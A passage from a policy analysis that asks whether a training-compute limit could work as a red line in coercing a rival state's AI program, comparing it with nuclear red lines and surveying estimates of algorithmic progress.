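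The reason is post-training, which is all the training that follows the first big stage, pre-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Then they found ways to use much more reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI was short of time and couldn't yet apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it used a smaller one. Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6, and the estimate of nearly 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra fits that.

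The limit therefore has to count reinforcement learning. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended measuring pre-training alone, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% more compute and developers repeated it too often to measure each time. But Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20% of R1's compute on post-training. A limit on pre-training alone would now leave developers free to expand the part of training that has been growing fastest.

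The terms would also have to specify which parts of reinforcement learning count. Erben and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move during self-play took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and learning from that move took about 10^11. If only the learning counted, an AI program with the same ratio could use more than 5 × 10^26 operations and declare 10^24. Erben and colleagues avoid this by counting every computation that updates the model's parameters, plus any that produces training material that depends on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's games qualify because they were tailored to its level of play at the time.

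**Fine-tuning an open model.** Anyone can download Llama 3.1, which Meta trained with about 4 × 10^25 operations. Suppose the limit is 10^25 and a state trains Llama further with 10^24. If the limit covers all the training a model has had, the state is in breach, but so is a student who makes a tiny adjustment on a laptop. If it covers only new training, the state complies while still benefiting from Meta's training.

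One solution is MIRI's separate allowance of 10^23 operations for fine-tuning. Scher and colleagues reason that nobody can recall a published model, but governments can prevent large changes to it. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) suggest in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that fine-tuning should count once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, since general performance improves measurably at about that point. For Llama 3.1, this would permit about 6 × 10^24 operations, sixty times MIRI's allowance. Under either rule, a developer might try to get around the limit with several permitted runs in a row, so the terms would have to add successive runs together.

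Splitting one run across several sites is a problem only if the terms define a run by the building it happens in. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters because no single one was big enough, according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model. Epoch AI thinks other developers may spread their training out further if they can't make runs longer. The terms could treat all the work that updates one model as one run, wherever it happens.

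It is harder to choose a counting rule for models that a developer trains separately and then joins. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 operations each and joins them into one. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest part, giving 10^25 instead of 10^26, because joining models may add little ability. They concede that developers could use this rule to hide compute. A regulator can tighten the rule if that happens, but a coercing state would do better to insist on the full sum from the start, because changing the rule later would look like a new demand.

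Careful wording can settle all of these cases. The demand could count every operation, at any site and in any number format, that updates a model or a part later built into it, and every operation that generates training material for that particular model. For existing models, counting could start on the day the terms take effect, with a lower limit. This wording is much more complicated than the simple figure that made a compute limit attractive, but engineers on both sides could apply it and get similar totals.

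### Distillation and longer thinking

Two other techniques are harder to cover. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing a model like this can cut the training compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. Under a limit of 10^26, a distilled model might perform like one trained from scratch with 10^27.

Epoch AI asks whether the compute that trained the stronger model should count towards the weaker one's total. If it did, a state could break the limit by training on a few thousand answers from a foreign chatbot. Otherwise, developers could use the stronger model's outputs to save compute without the original training counting towards their limit. A compromise would be to count only the compute used to produce the outputs, but that amount is hard to establish. Erben and colleagues note that a developer may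 generate 100 answers and keep the best one, and that inspectors can't easily tell from a dataset whether a model wrote it, or which model did. They recommend leaving out of the count any material that could also train other models, whereas the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts.

A coercer could allow for distillation by setting its limit ten times lower than it otherwise would. That would protect it against the largest compute saving in Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate, but it would also hold a target that never distils anything to a tenth of the training compute it would otherwise be allowed. Keeping the higher limit might be tolerable if no model above it existed anywhere, because the target would have no stronger model to learn from. But a target could now learn from models it trained before the demand, or from those of the coercer's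 own companies.

The other technique is to give a finished model more computation for each answer, so that it can reason at greater length or write many answers and pick the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can usually replace about 99% of the training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations might then perform as well as one trained with 10^26. They caution that this substitution works only within certain limits and that the experiments behind their estimates had other purposes. Still, it would weaken a training limit most for the uses that a coercer would most want to prevent. A service with millions of customers could not afford 1,000 times more compute for every answer, but a government that wanted help with a few hundred problems in weapons design could.

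None of the rules above would cover this, because the model's parameters don't change. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to take inference into account, which would be a modest extra burden for a developer filling in a form. A state that demanded the same of a country under threat would be asking for much more than a halt to large training runs. It would be rationing the country's use of its existing models, and inspectors would have to watch ordinary AI services as well as training runs.

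## Why nuclear programs have clearer lines than AI programs

Governments have threatened force over other countries' nuclear programs for decades, and each time they have had to decide which step towards a bomb to forbid. Their experience helps in judging a compute limit, because a target can defeat a line without openly defying it. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, argued that states in a crisis look for grey areas in each other's red lines and take what they can there without attacking. The opponent must then accept the loss or start the fighting. Two-thirds of the land grabs he counted since 1918 targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous border.

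Altman traced these grey areas to four weaknesses, which he and another political scientist, Nicholas Miller, later looked for in nuclear red lines:

- An arbitrary line falls at a point where nothing important changes. The target can cross it by a small step, and the coercer then has to justify a war over a trivial difference.
- An imprecise line leaves room to disagree about whether a particular act crosses it.
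- An unverifiable line is one that the target can cross without the coercer finding out.
- An incomplete line leaves open another route to the same result. When the Soviet Union closed the roads and railways to West Berlin in 1948, the Western powers supplied the city by air.

The theory is about deterrence, but it also applies to an end state. Once the target has stopped its large training runs and the coercer has stopped its strikes, the compute limit becomes a red line, because the coercer would resume its strikes if the target crossed it.

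### The physics behind nuclear lines

A nuclear explosion is a very fast chain reaction, in which neutrons from one splitting atom split others. In a small lump of material, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. A bare sphere of weapons-grade uranium has to weigh about 50 kg to keep a reaction going, and one of plutonium about 10 kg. Bomb designers can use less by surrounding the material with a layer that reflects neutrons back, or by compressing it with explosives. The minimum mass falls with the square of the density, so doubling the density cuts it to a quarter, but any bomb still takes kilograms of material.

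The kilograms of uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb are hard to get. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that uranium bombs need, and a country usually raises that share by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3% to 5% uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90%. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a chemical plant has to separate it from the spent fuel.

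This is why outsiders watch the material more than anything else. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) describes it as a bottleneck that is fairly easy to observe and count. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can weigh a country's declared stocks and measure how enriched they are.

### Four places to draw a nuclear line

A ban on test explosions passes three of Altman's tests. An explosion differs in kind from every earlier step, both sides can recognize one, and instruments can usually detect it from abroad. Doubtful cases, such as a flash that an American satellite recorded in 1979 and that experts still argue about, are rare.

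The test ban is incomplete. In 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union discovered that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert, and they pressed it to stop. According to Levite and Dalton, South Africa went on to build a handful of weapons in secret. India exploded a device in 1974 but probably didn't start making weapons until the 1980s or early 1990s. A coercer that relied on a test ban would have left South Africa's arsenal alone and might have attacked India years before it had any weapons.

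Forbidding an assembled weapon comes closer to what a coercer fears. But assembly can take place in an ordinary-looking workshop, and the two sides may disagree about what counts as a weapon. Pakistan reportedly kept its fissile cores, warheads and delivery vehicles apart in the early 1990s, which put it "a screwdriver's turn away" from a bomb. In 1968 Israel's ambassador to Washington, Yitzhak Rabin, held that a device nobody had tested or announced was not a nuclear weapon. American officials wanted Israel to promise not to introduce nuclear weapons into the region, and Rabin's definition was unlikely to reassure them.

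An enrichment level of 90% is much more precise, but it is also somewhat arbitrary. A bomb can use less enriched uranium if it uses more of it, and nearly all the enrichment work comes before a country gets close to 90%. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. To reach 20%, a plant has to remove about 965 of the others, leaving 35 atoms in total. Reaching 60% means removing about 23 more, and reaching 90% only about four more after that. (These figures ignore the uranium-235 that a real plant loses along the way.) The 90% line also doesn't cover plutonium, and a small undeclared centrifuge plant is hard to find.

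The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", its estimate of the material needed for a first-generation weapon, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. The figure has a basis in physics, but a skilled designer needs less and an unskilled one may fail with more. A country's military power therefore does not change when its uranium stock grows from 24 kg to 25 kg.

A line drawn later in a program catches fewer innocent activities but leaves the coercer less time to respond. President Obama's line for Iran was "no nuclear weapon", while Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's was "no nuclear weapons capability". Hymans and Gratias traced the disagreement to unstated assumptions about nuclear tests. Netanyahu's position was based on the assumption that a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium was practically a bomb, because Iran had no technical need to test one.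 Obama's was based on the assumption that Iran would carry out a test once it was ready to build an arsenal.

Hymans and Gratias thought it very unlikely that Iran would build an untested arsenal, as Israel is believed to have done, and so found Obama's line easier to defend. But their conclusion is a forecast of one government's behaviour, and South Africa had built an untested arsenal. If a coercer made the same forecast and was wrong, it might not find out until the weapons existed.

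Netanyahu's red line was also imprecise. At the United Nations in September 2012, he held up a drawing of a bomb and drew a red line near the top, at a mark labelled 90%. He meant 90% of the way to having enough material for a bomb, but some of his audience thought he meant 90% enrichment.

Coercers still tend to prefer lines about material, because the later steps toward a weapon are harder to see. In December 2021, *A Redline for Iran?* (Brewer and Miller 2021) estimated that Iran would need perhaps a month to make enough enriched uranium for a bomb, and probably another year or two to build a weapon that a missile could carry. Inspectors don't track that later work, so it would be much harder to detect and stop.

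### Threshold states

Some countries deliberately stop after they have the material for a nuclear weapon but before they build one. Levite and Dalton call a country a nuclear threshold state if it could acquire a nuclear device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, compared Iran's position to having made a car's engine and gearbox separately, in a television interview in February 2024.

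Nuclear analysts have no agreed way to tell when a country has reached the nuclear threshold. Levite and Dalton list five things it needs: fissile material, the ability to build a warhead, a delivery vehicle, armed forces able to handle the weapon, and a strategy for holding back and moving quickly later. The IAEA routinely monitors only the first. Estimates of the other four depend on who makes them. Iraqi scientists promised Saddam Hussein faster progress than was technically possible. Foreign analysts may judge a program by how their own country built its bombs decades earlier.

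The law doesn't settle the question either. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to manufacture or otherwise acquire them, but the treaty doesn't define "manufacture". Levite and Dalton write that its negotiators understood this. Many governments would give up the bomb only if they could keep the means to build one in an emergency. The treaty also lets them withdraw with 90 days' notice. A country can therefore get very close to a weapon while obeying the rules, and inspectors' reports may help it look respectable.

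A coercer can infer little about danger from how close a country is to a bomb without also knowing what the country wants. Japan has been able to separate plutonium since the 1970s and could probably build a weapon within months, yet it shows little sign of planning to. Iran was the only country without nuclear weapons that was enriching uranium to 60% until Israel and the United States bombed its facilities in 2025. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, criticised the early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb for concentrating too much on red lines. He thought policymakers preferred things they could measure and so neglected the other side's goals.

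All this makes nuclear lines blurrier than a comparison with AI often suggests. But the unclear cases fall between two conditions that everyone recognises, since a country with no weapons-usable material can't build a bomb and one with tested warheads on missiles already has it.

### A compute limit under the same four tests

| Weakness | Ban on nuclear tests | Limit of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
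| Arbitrary | No. An explosion differs in kind from earlier steps. | Yes. Runs of 0.99 and 1.01 × 10^26 give nearly identical models. |
| Imprecise | Hardly | Not if both sides accept detailed counting rules |
| Unverifiable | Rarely | Partly. Outsiders can see large data centres but not what the chips are doing. |
| Incomplete | Yes. It permits an untested arsenal. | Yes. Distillation, longer thinking and better methods can make up for training compute. |

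A training-compute limit resembles the 90% enrichment line because both are exact numbers at points where nothing sudden happens, but the facts surrounding the two numbers differ.

Physicists can calculate how much uranium a given bomb design needs, but nobody can yet calculate how much compute a dangerous AI model needs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open research questions how much compute different worrying capabilities require and which AI activities could serve as red lines. A coercer that demands a stop at 25 kg of highly enriched uranium can explain to its own public and to the target why that amount matters, whereas a coercer that demands a stop at 10^26 FLOP has to admit that the right figure might be 10^25 or 10^28.

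There are also few legitimate peaceful reasons to enrich uranium beyond 20%, as Levite and Dalton note, so a country that does it has to explain why. AI chips have many ordinary uses. The same cluster can train a model that plans cyberattacks, train one that helps doctors, or answer customers' questions, so a company can justify buying 100,000 chips on commercial grounds alone.

A training run also gives no outward sign when it passes 10^26 operations, whereas a nuclear test shakes the ground. The developer may not announce the model for months, or may use it only inside the company. A coercer could treat the model's release as proof, but the target would already have had the model for some time. A coercer worried about military uses would also care most about the models that nobody releases.

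Despite its gaps, the NPT also gives the possession of nuclear weapons a legal meaning. It recognises only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and the other members have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. No treaty defines what it means for a country to "have" dangerous AI or forbids any country to train it. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that governments now see AI training as a normal, legitimate activity and missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable. A coercer would be threatening war over something that its own companies do openly.

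AI researchers seem to recognise that clear lines are hard to draw for AI. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 of them, who were divided on red lines. Even supporters saw problems. One participant, from a nonprofit, said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A researcher at a leading AI company expected verification to be "a nightmare". Another participant worried that a line would block useful work if governments drew it too early and would be useless if they drew it too late. The sample is small and wasn't random, and the interviews were about automated AI research, not compute limits. But the trade-off in the first complaint also applies to the nuclear test ban, which is precise because it ignores most of what goes into an arsenal.

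One former company researcher viewed simple rules more favourably, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This is an advantage for a war aim, because a target that doesn't trust the coercer's judgement might still accept a rule that leaves little room for it.

### The dispute over MAIM's red lines

The MAIM proposal forbids "destabilizing" AI projects, and its critics say that no state could tell when a rival had started one. David Abecassis makes this case most systematically in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), where he argues that a red line can deter only if the unwanted act is impossible without crossing it, the deterring state can monitor the line, and both sides can understand it.

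Abecassis tests these conditions on the example that MAIM's supporters usually give, an "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and colleagues define as fully autonomous AI research and development. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and suggest that even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year.

Abecassis mainly objects that this line comes very late. If a recursion produced decisive weapons within weeks, a rival would have almost no time to notice and respond. A recursion also has no clear starting point, because AI systems take over research gradually. A state could advance by steps that each look too small to punish, which strategists call salami slicing. Moving the line back to the abilities that make a recursion possible doesn't help much, because those abilities come with general progress.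 A model that a company trains to be good at programming will probably also be good at AI research.

He also finds the proposal circular. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage. But the threat requires a line that the threatening state can monitor, and the state can't monitor this one until it has the inspections.

Wildeford and Delaney reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with nuclear deterrence. They write that everyone knows a nuclear strike calls for retaliation, but that no step in AI development is as unmistakable. In a footnote, they add that building a bomb is also quite a clear red line for countries outside the official nuclear powers. The history of threshold states suggests that this line is less clear than they claim, although it is still clearer than any in AI development.

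In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to these critics that a recursion is a specific activity, and that most projections have it taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which is enough time to disrupt it. If a recursion proved too late a line, the inspections that MAIM encourages would help states commit to earlier ones.

Hendrycks and Khoja's more important reply is that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also use inexact words like "reasonable" and still affect what people do. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be too vague, but they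 expect governments to clarify the limits by talking to each other or, if that fails, through early acts of sabotage that show a rival it has gone too far.

This defence works well for deterrence but poorly for a war aim. A government facing a vague threat can stay well away from the doubtful area, since nobody needs to attack a power grid as part of normal business. AI companies can't stay away as easily, because their business is improving their models. A government already under attack can't end the attack through general caution. It needs to know which training runs to stop, and it can't work that out from the word "reasonable" when each side judges for itself and there is no court to decide what is reasonable.

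Sabotage is also hard to use as a warning, because the target has to recognise it as one. The covert sabotage in MAIM's escalation ladder works partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, so the target may not realise that anyone attacked it. The attacker could claim responsibility, but the target would still have to guess which feature of its program had provoked the attack.

The two sides agree more on what to do next than on whether MAIM works. MIRI would draw the red line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier lines with wider safety margins may be necessary. A commenter defending MAIM below Wildeford and Delaney's article gives an example of a line that needs no inspectors at first. A state could threaten any project that tries to build a large underground data centre.

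A compute limit falls between these early lines and a recursion. It is less circular than the original proposal, because satellites can find the biggest data centres before anyone has agreed to inspections, and the coercer can start by demanding access to those. But it doesn't forbid a recursion. The 10,000 artificial researchers would be copies of a finished model, so running them is inference, and many of their experiments could use training runs far below the limit. The limit is easier to state than a recursion, but it covers only part of what a coercer that feared a recursion above all would want to prevent.

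### Whether a round number could become a line

Supporters of a compute limit can reply that lines don't need a physical basis. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon is no better than 11:40, but each person expected the other to think of it. Such an answer is now called a focal point.

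Schelling thought that enemies limit wars by stopping at rivers and borders, or by using no poison gas at all, because these limits stand out and each side can expect the other to notice them. A rule allowing some gas would raise questions about how much and where, so a complete ban is simpler. On this view, 10^26 FLOP could work as a limit simply because it is a round number that both governments already know.

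Nuclear policy offers some support for setting a limit by convention. The IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched from 20%, though the mass that a bomb needs falls smoothly as enrichment rises, with no sudden change at that point. Yet governments and inspectors around the world treat 20% as important, and a country that goes past it attracts attention. Crossing the line stands out partly because ordinary reactors use far less enriched fuel, so most countries have no reason to come near it.

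A training-compute line at 10^26 operations would lack the support that nuclear lines have. Developers have crossed it for ordinary commercial reasons, and in California, where it has legal force, crossing it means extra paperwork. With each peaceful crossing, governments and companies learn that the number isn't a boundary between peace and war. A coercing state could try to change that by declaration, but its own companies would already have helped make crossing the line routine.

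There are also several equally round numbers to choose from. MIRI's draft treaty uses 10^24, the EU 10^25 and California 10^26. A focal point helps parties coordinate when one answer stands out, so the existing laws narrow the choice without settling it. China, in particular, has no obvious reason to treat a figure from an American state law as the natural limit.

Even if both sides agree on a compute limit, they can disagree about whether a training run exceeds it. The two standard ways of estimating training compute can differ by a factor of two. If the target honestly reported a run of 7 × 10^25, the coercer might estimate 1.4 × 10^26 and conclude that the target was cheating. When the limit is a river, both sides can usually tell whether an army has crossed it. The coercer could leave a margin and strike only if its estimate exceeded 2 × 10^26, but a target that learned of the margin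 would treat 2 × 10^26 as the real limit.

Perhaps the best focal point is the size of the largest training run so far. Banning anything larger doesn't require a choice between powers of ten, and the status quo is a natural place for two rivals to stop. This favours a limit at the frontier, about 10^27 FLOP in late 2026. The two governments would still have to agree on how large the largest run was, and companies keep such figures secret. They would also need to exchange these figures before the threat, since a number that first appears in an ultimatum has had no time to become a convention.

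Enough people would also have to know about the convention. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM can work only if the key parties already believe in it, and that there is always somebody "who doesn't get the word". With a compute limit, that could be a company that starts a large run without knowing that a foreign government now regards such runs as a cause for war. Two governments can lower this risk by publishing the limit and requiring their developers to report planned runs.

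Agreeing on a compute limit also doesn't fix how capable a model can be under it. If two armies agree to stop at a river, the land on the far bank is no more dangerous a year later. But a training run just below 10^26 FLOP may produce a much stronger model next year than it does today, even though the target is still keeping to the limit.

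## How better algorithms weaken a fixed compute limit

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, with about as much compute as it had used for GPT-3 five years earlier. Epoch AI points out that the newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Any compute limit that permitted GPT-3 would also have permitted the more capable model.

Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although it comes from better training data as well as better methods. It threatens the second of the five premises, that the limit keeps meeting the coercer's concern. The faster efficiency improves, the sooner the limit stops doing so, and published estimates of the improvement range from less than 2× to about 60× a year.

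### Effective compute

Effective compute puts the size of a training run and the quality of its methods into one number:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency

Today's methods have an efficiency of 1. If a new method gets the same result from half as many operations, efficiency rises to 2, and a run of 10^26 FLOP has an effective compute of 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Suppose efficiency grows by a factor g every year. A capability that needs C operations today will then need fewer after t years:

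compute needed = C ÷ g^t

If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train now would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year, 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, and 10^24 after about 4.2 years. The same hundredfold fall would take two years at 10× a year and about 1.1 years at 60×.

The same arithmetic applies to safety margins. A coercer might believe that a dangerous system would take 10^28 operations with current methods, and set the limit at 10^26 to be safe. That hundredfold margin would be gone in 4.2 years if algorithms improved 3× a year, or in 1.1 years at 60×. If the danger begins at 10^27 instead, the margin is only tenfold and would last about two years at the slow rate or seven months at the fast one.

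Algorithmic progress also makes cheating easier. As the compute needed for a capability falls, the data centre needed for it shrinks towards a size that outsiders might miss.

### Estimates from 3× to 60× a year

The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2024. They fitted a statistical model, in which efficiency grows steadily with time, to results from hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that efficiency grew about 3× a year, so the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months. The 95% confidence interval, which Ho later recalculated with updated data, runs from 1.5× to 64×. The estimate covers only pre-training, in a period that ended before developers began to train reasoning models, so it is better treated as a historical estimate than as a forecast.

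MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, reports much higher rates for 2023 to 2025. Scher used several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any model before them. The slope of the line gives the rate at which the required compute fell. The median slope was 16× a year, and an average weighted toward the scores he trusted most was about 60×. For the following year he forecast 20×, with an 80% chance that the true rate would lie between 2× and 200×.

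As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The newer one came out about seven and a half months after the older, took roughly a tenth of the compute to train, and scored higher. At that rate, the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance would fall by about 40× a year. But the newer model also reasons at length before it answers, so it uses more compute each time someone runs it, which offsets part of the saving in training.

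In February 2026 Ho reviewed all the available estimates, including his own, in a newsletter for Epoch AI. His best guess was 10× a year, counting post-training, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. He added that this guess might change from day to day.

Some other estimates are close to the original figure. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates about 3.5× a year from the length of the software tasks that models can complete. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) attributes about 3× a year to algorithms, after removing the effects of cheaper chips and competition between sellers. That figure comes from the price of running models, so it can't confirm a rate for training compute, because a developer may spend more on training a small model to run it cheaply.

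### Why the estimates disagree

Most of these rates are estimated from very few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that were a normal month of progress, efficiency would be growing by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, a year. That is implausible, but a trend line fitted to only three or four models can also give an implausible rate, and one of Scher's lines gave a rate of 30,000×.

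Developers often keep their training compute secret, so the data omit many of the best models or rely on outsiders' guesses about them. Because data were scarce, Ho's 2024 paper made the simplifying assumption that all developers are equally efficient at any given date. Parker Whitfill has since argued that this assumption could make the estimated rate of algorithmic progress much too high or too low, and Ho calls the objection potentially devastating.

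The estimates also depend on the choice of test. Developers tune their models to popular benchmarks, which makes recent models look better than they are in practical use. Scher's index also includes tasks, such as operating software tools, that hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023, so older models score badly on it. He defends this choice by arguing that people care about what models can do now. A coercer might agree, but is concerned with particular dangerous abilities, and no estimate measures how fast the compute needed for those is falling.

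The largest source of confusion is that the studies measure two different things. The first is how fast followers catch up, meaning how much less compute the next developer needs to match an existing model. The second is how fast better methods push the frontier forward, meaning how much more capable the best model that a given amount of compute can produce becomes. Followers have an easier task because they know the goal is reachable and can train on the leading model's outputs. Epoch AI notes that such training may reduce the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability without giving access to a higher one.

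Scher measures how fast developers catch up with existing models. His rates are therefore the right ones for a coercer who fears that the target will rebuild an existing model in a small, hidden data centre. They are less useful to a coercer who fears a superintelligence that nobody has built, because no stronger model exists to copy. Progress at the frontier is probably slower, but it is harder to measure, because a direct measurement would compare today's best model with one trained by last year's methods on ten or a hundred times the compute, and nobody pays to train such a model just for the comparison.

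### Gains that appear only at large scale

The formula for effective compute uses the same efficiency number for small and large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by training small models with and without the best-known innovations of the past decade.

Most of the innovations made little difference. The researchers reverted four components of a modern transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to older designs. The gains from the four improvements, measured one at a time, multiply to 3.4×, but together the improvements gave a gain of only 1.3×.

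The transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM, an older type of network, grows with the size of the run. The modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. In 2022 researchers corrected the rule for dividing compute between more parameters and more data. This correction, called Chinchilla after the model that demonstrated it, also matters more as runs get larger, with little effect in small runs and a great deal in big ones.

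Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimate a total gain of about 3,360× since 2012, or 2.1× a year. An earlier version of the paper gave 2.23× a year at 10^23 FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes account for about 1,300× of that total gain, and all the other innovations they tested account for 2.6×. For a run of only 10^16 FLOP, the decade's total gain could be as little as 20×.

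So much of what earlier studies attributed to new ideas may have come from training larger models. Steven Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then invented nothing, but kept training larger models. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times greater at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, the standard method would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, even though the algorithms had not changed.

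A compute limit would end such gains, because training runs could no longer grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that a fixed cap should last longer than people had assumed, so the case for also restricting research is weaker. Using the earlier version of the results, it calculates that for runs held at 10^18 FLOP, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 13 months. At that rate, a hundredfold gain takes a little over seven years. The true rate may be slower, because the calculation spreads the gain over the years from 2017. Spread over the whole period since 2012, the same gain is only about 1.5× a year.

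The best argument that a fixed limit could last is that new methods help most in large runs, but this supports a low limit much better than a high one. A run of 10^18 operations is a hundred million times smaller than one of 10^26. If the argument is right, a developer working at 10^26 is well placed to benefit from the next method. The limit would stop the target from improving its transformers by making them ever larger, but if someone invented a successor to the transformer, the target could apply it at 10^26 and get the whole gain at once.

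Progress of that sort would also come in jumps. If two changes account for most of a decade's gains, a compute limit might stay effective for several years and then lose most of its effect within months of one published paper. An average rate of 2.1× a year would have been little help to a coercer in predicting when.

The experiments were also very small. They used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for the LSTMs, so a limit of 10^26 is at least eight orders of magnitude above anything the researchers trained. The result depends heavily on how quickly the transformer's advantage grows with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues varied that rate by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured performance at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×, or roughly 1.8× to 2.6× a year. This range doesn't account for the chance that the trend changes at larger,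 untested scales.

### How much comes from data

Better data may explain part of what the architecture experiments leave out. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the oldest data with the newest was equivalent to using 12 times as much compute, and replacing the oldest recipe with the newest was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. Replacing both was equivalent to using about 15 times as much, or a gain of 1.57× a year.

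Byrnes gets a similar rate from a different comparison. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2, a model from 2019, at about one six-hundredth of the original cost. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6 and more efficient use of the chips for another 2.5. That leaves a factor of 40 for better algorithms and data over seven years, or about 1.7× a year.

Some of what developers call algorithmic progress would not weaken a limit set in FLOP. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 4× a year. Byrnes suspects that this figure includes engineering that keeps chips busy more of the time. Such engineering lets a developer finish a run of 10^26 operations sooner, but the run still uses 10^26 operations. It would therefore weaken a cap on cluster size but not a cap on training compute.

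These low rates also come from small models, and it isn't clear whether the rates for larger models would be higher or lower. Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering helps small models more than large ones, which can learn from almost any data. But they didn't test synthetic data or reinforcement learning, and they say that many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may depend strongly on scale, since a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before a developer can reward it, but Forethought found no study that settles the question.

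The leading companies' recent progress is hard to explain if algorithmic efficiency improves by less than 2× a year. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less training compute. Progress therefore continued under conditions close to those a compute limit would create.

The estimates imply very different lifetimes for the same limit.

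| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Time for a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 10 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023, extrapolated from small models | 2.1× | 6.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 4.2 years |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess in 2026) | All training | 10× | 2 years |
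| MIRI (Scher's forecast) | Catching up with existing models | 20× | 1.5 years |
| MIRI (Scher's weighted average) | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60× | 1.1 years |

The middle of the table seems most relevant to a limit near the frontier. The first two rows leave out reinforcement learning and most of the other methods that developers now rely on, while the last two include the advantage of learning from a stronger model. A coercer could reasonably plan for about two to four years, though the error bars on Ho's 2026 estimate alone allow anything from 14 months to more than six years.

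### Whether a limit would slow the progress that erodes it

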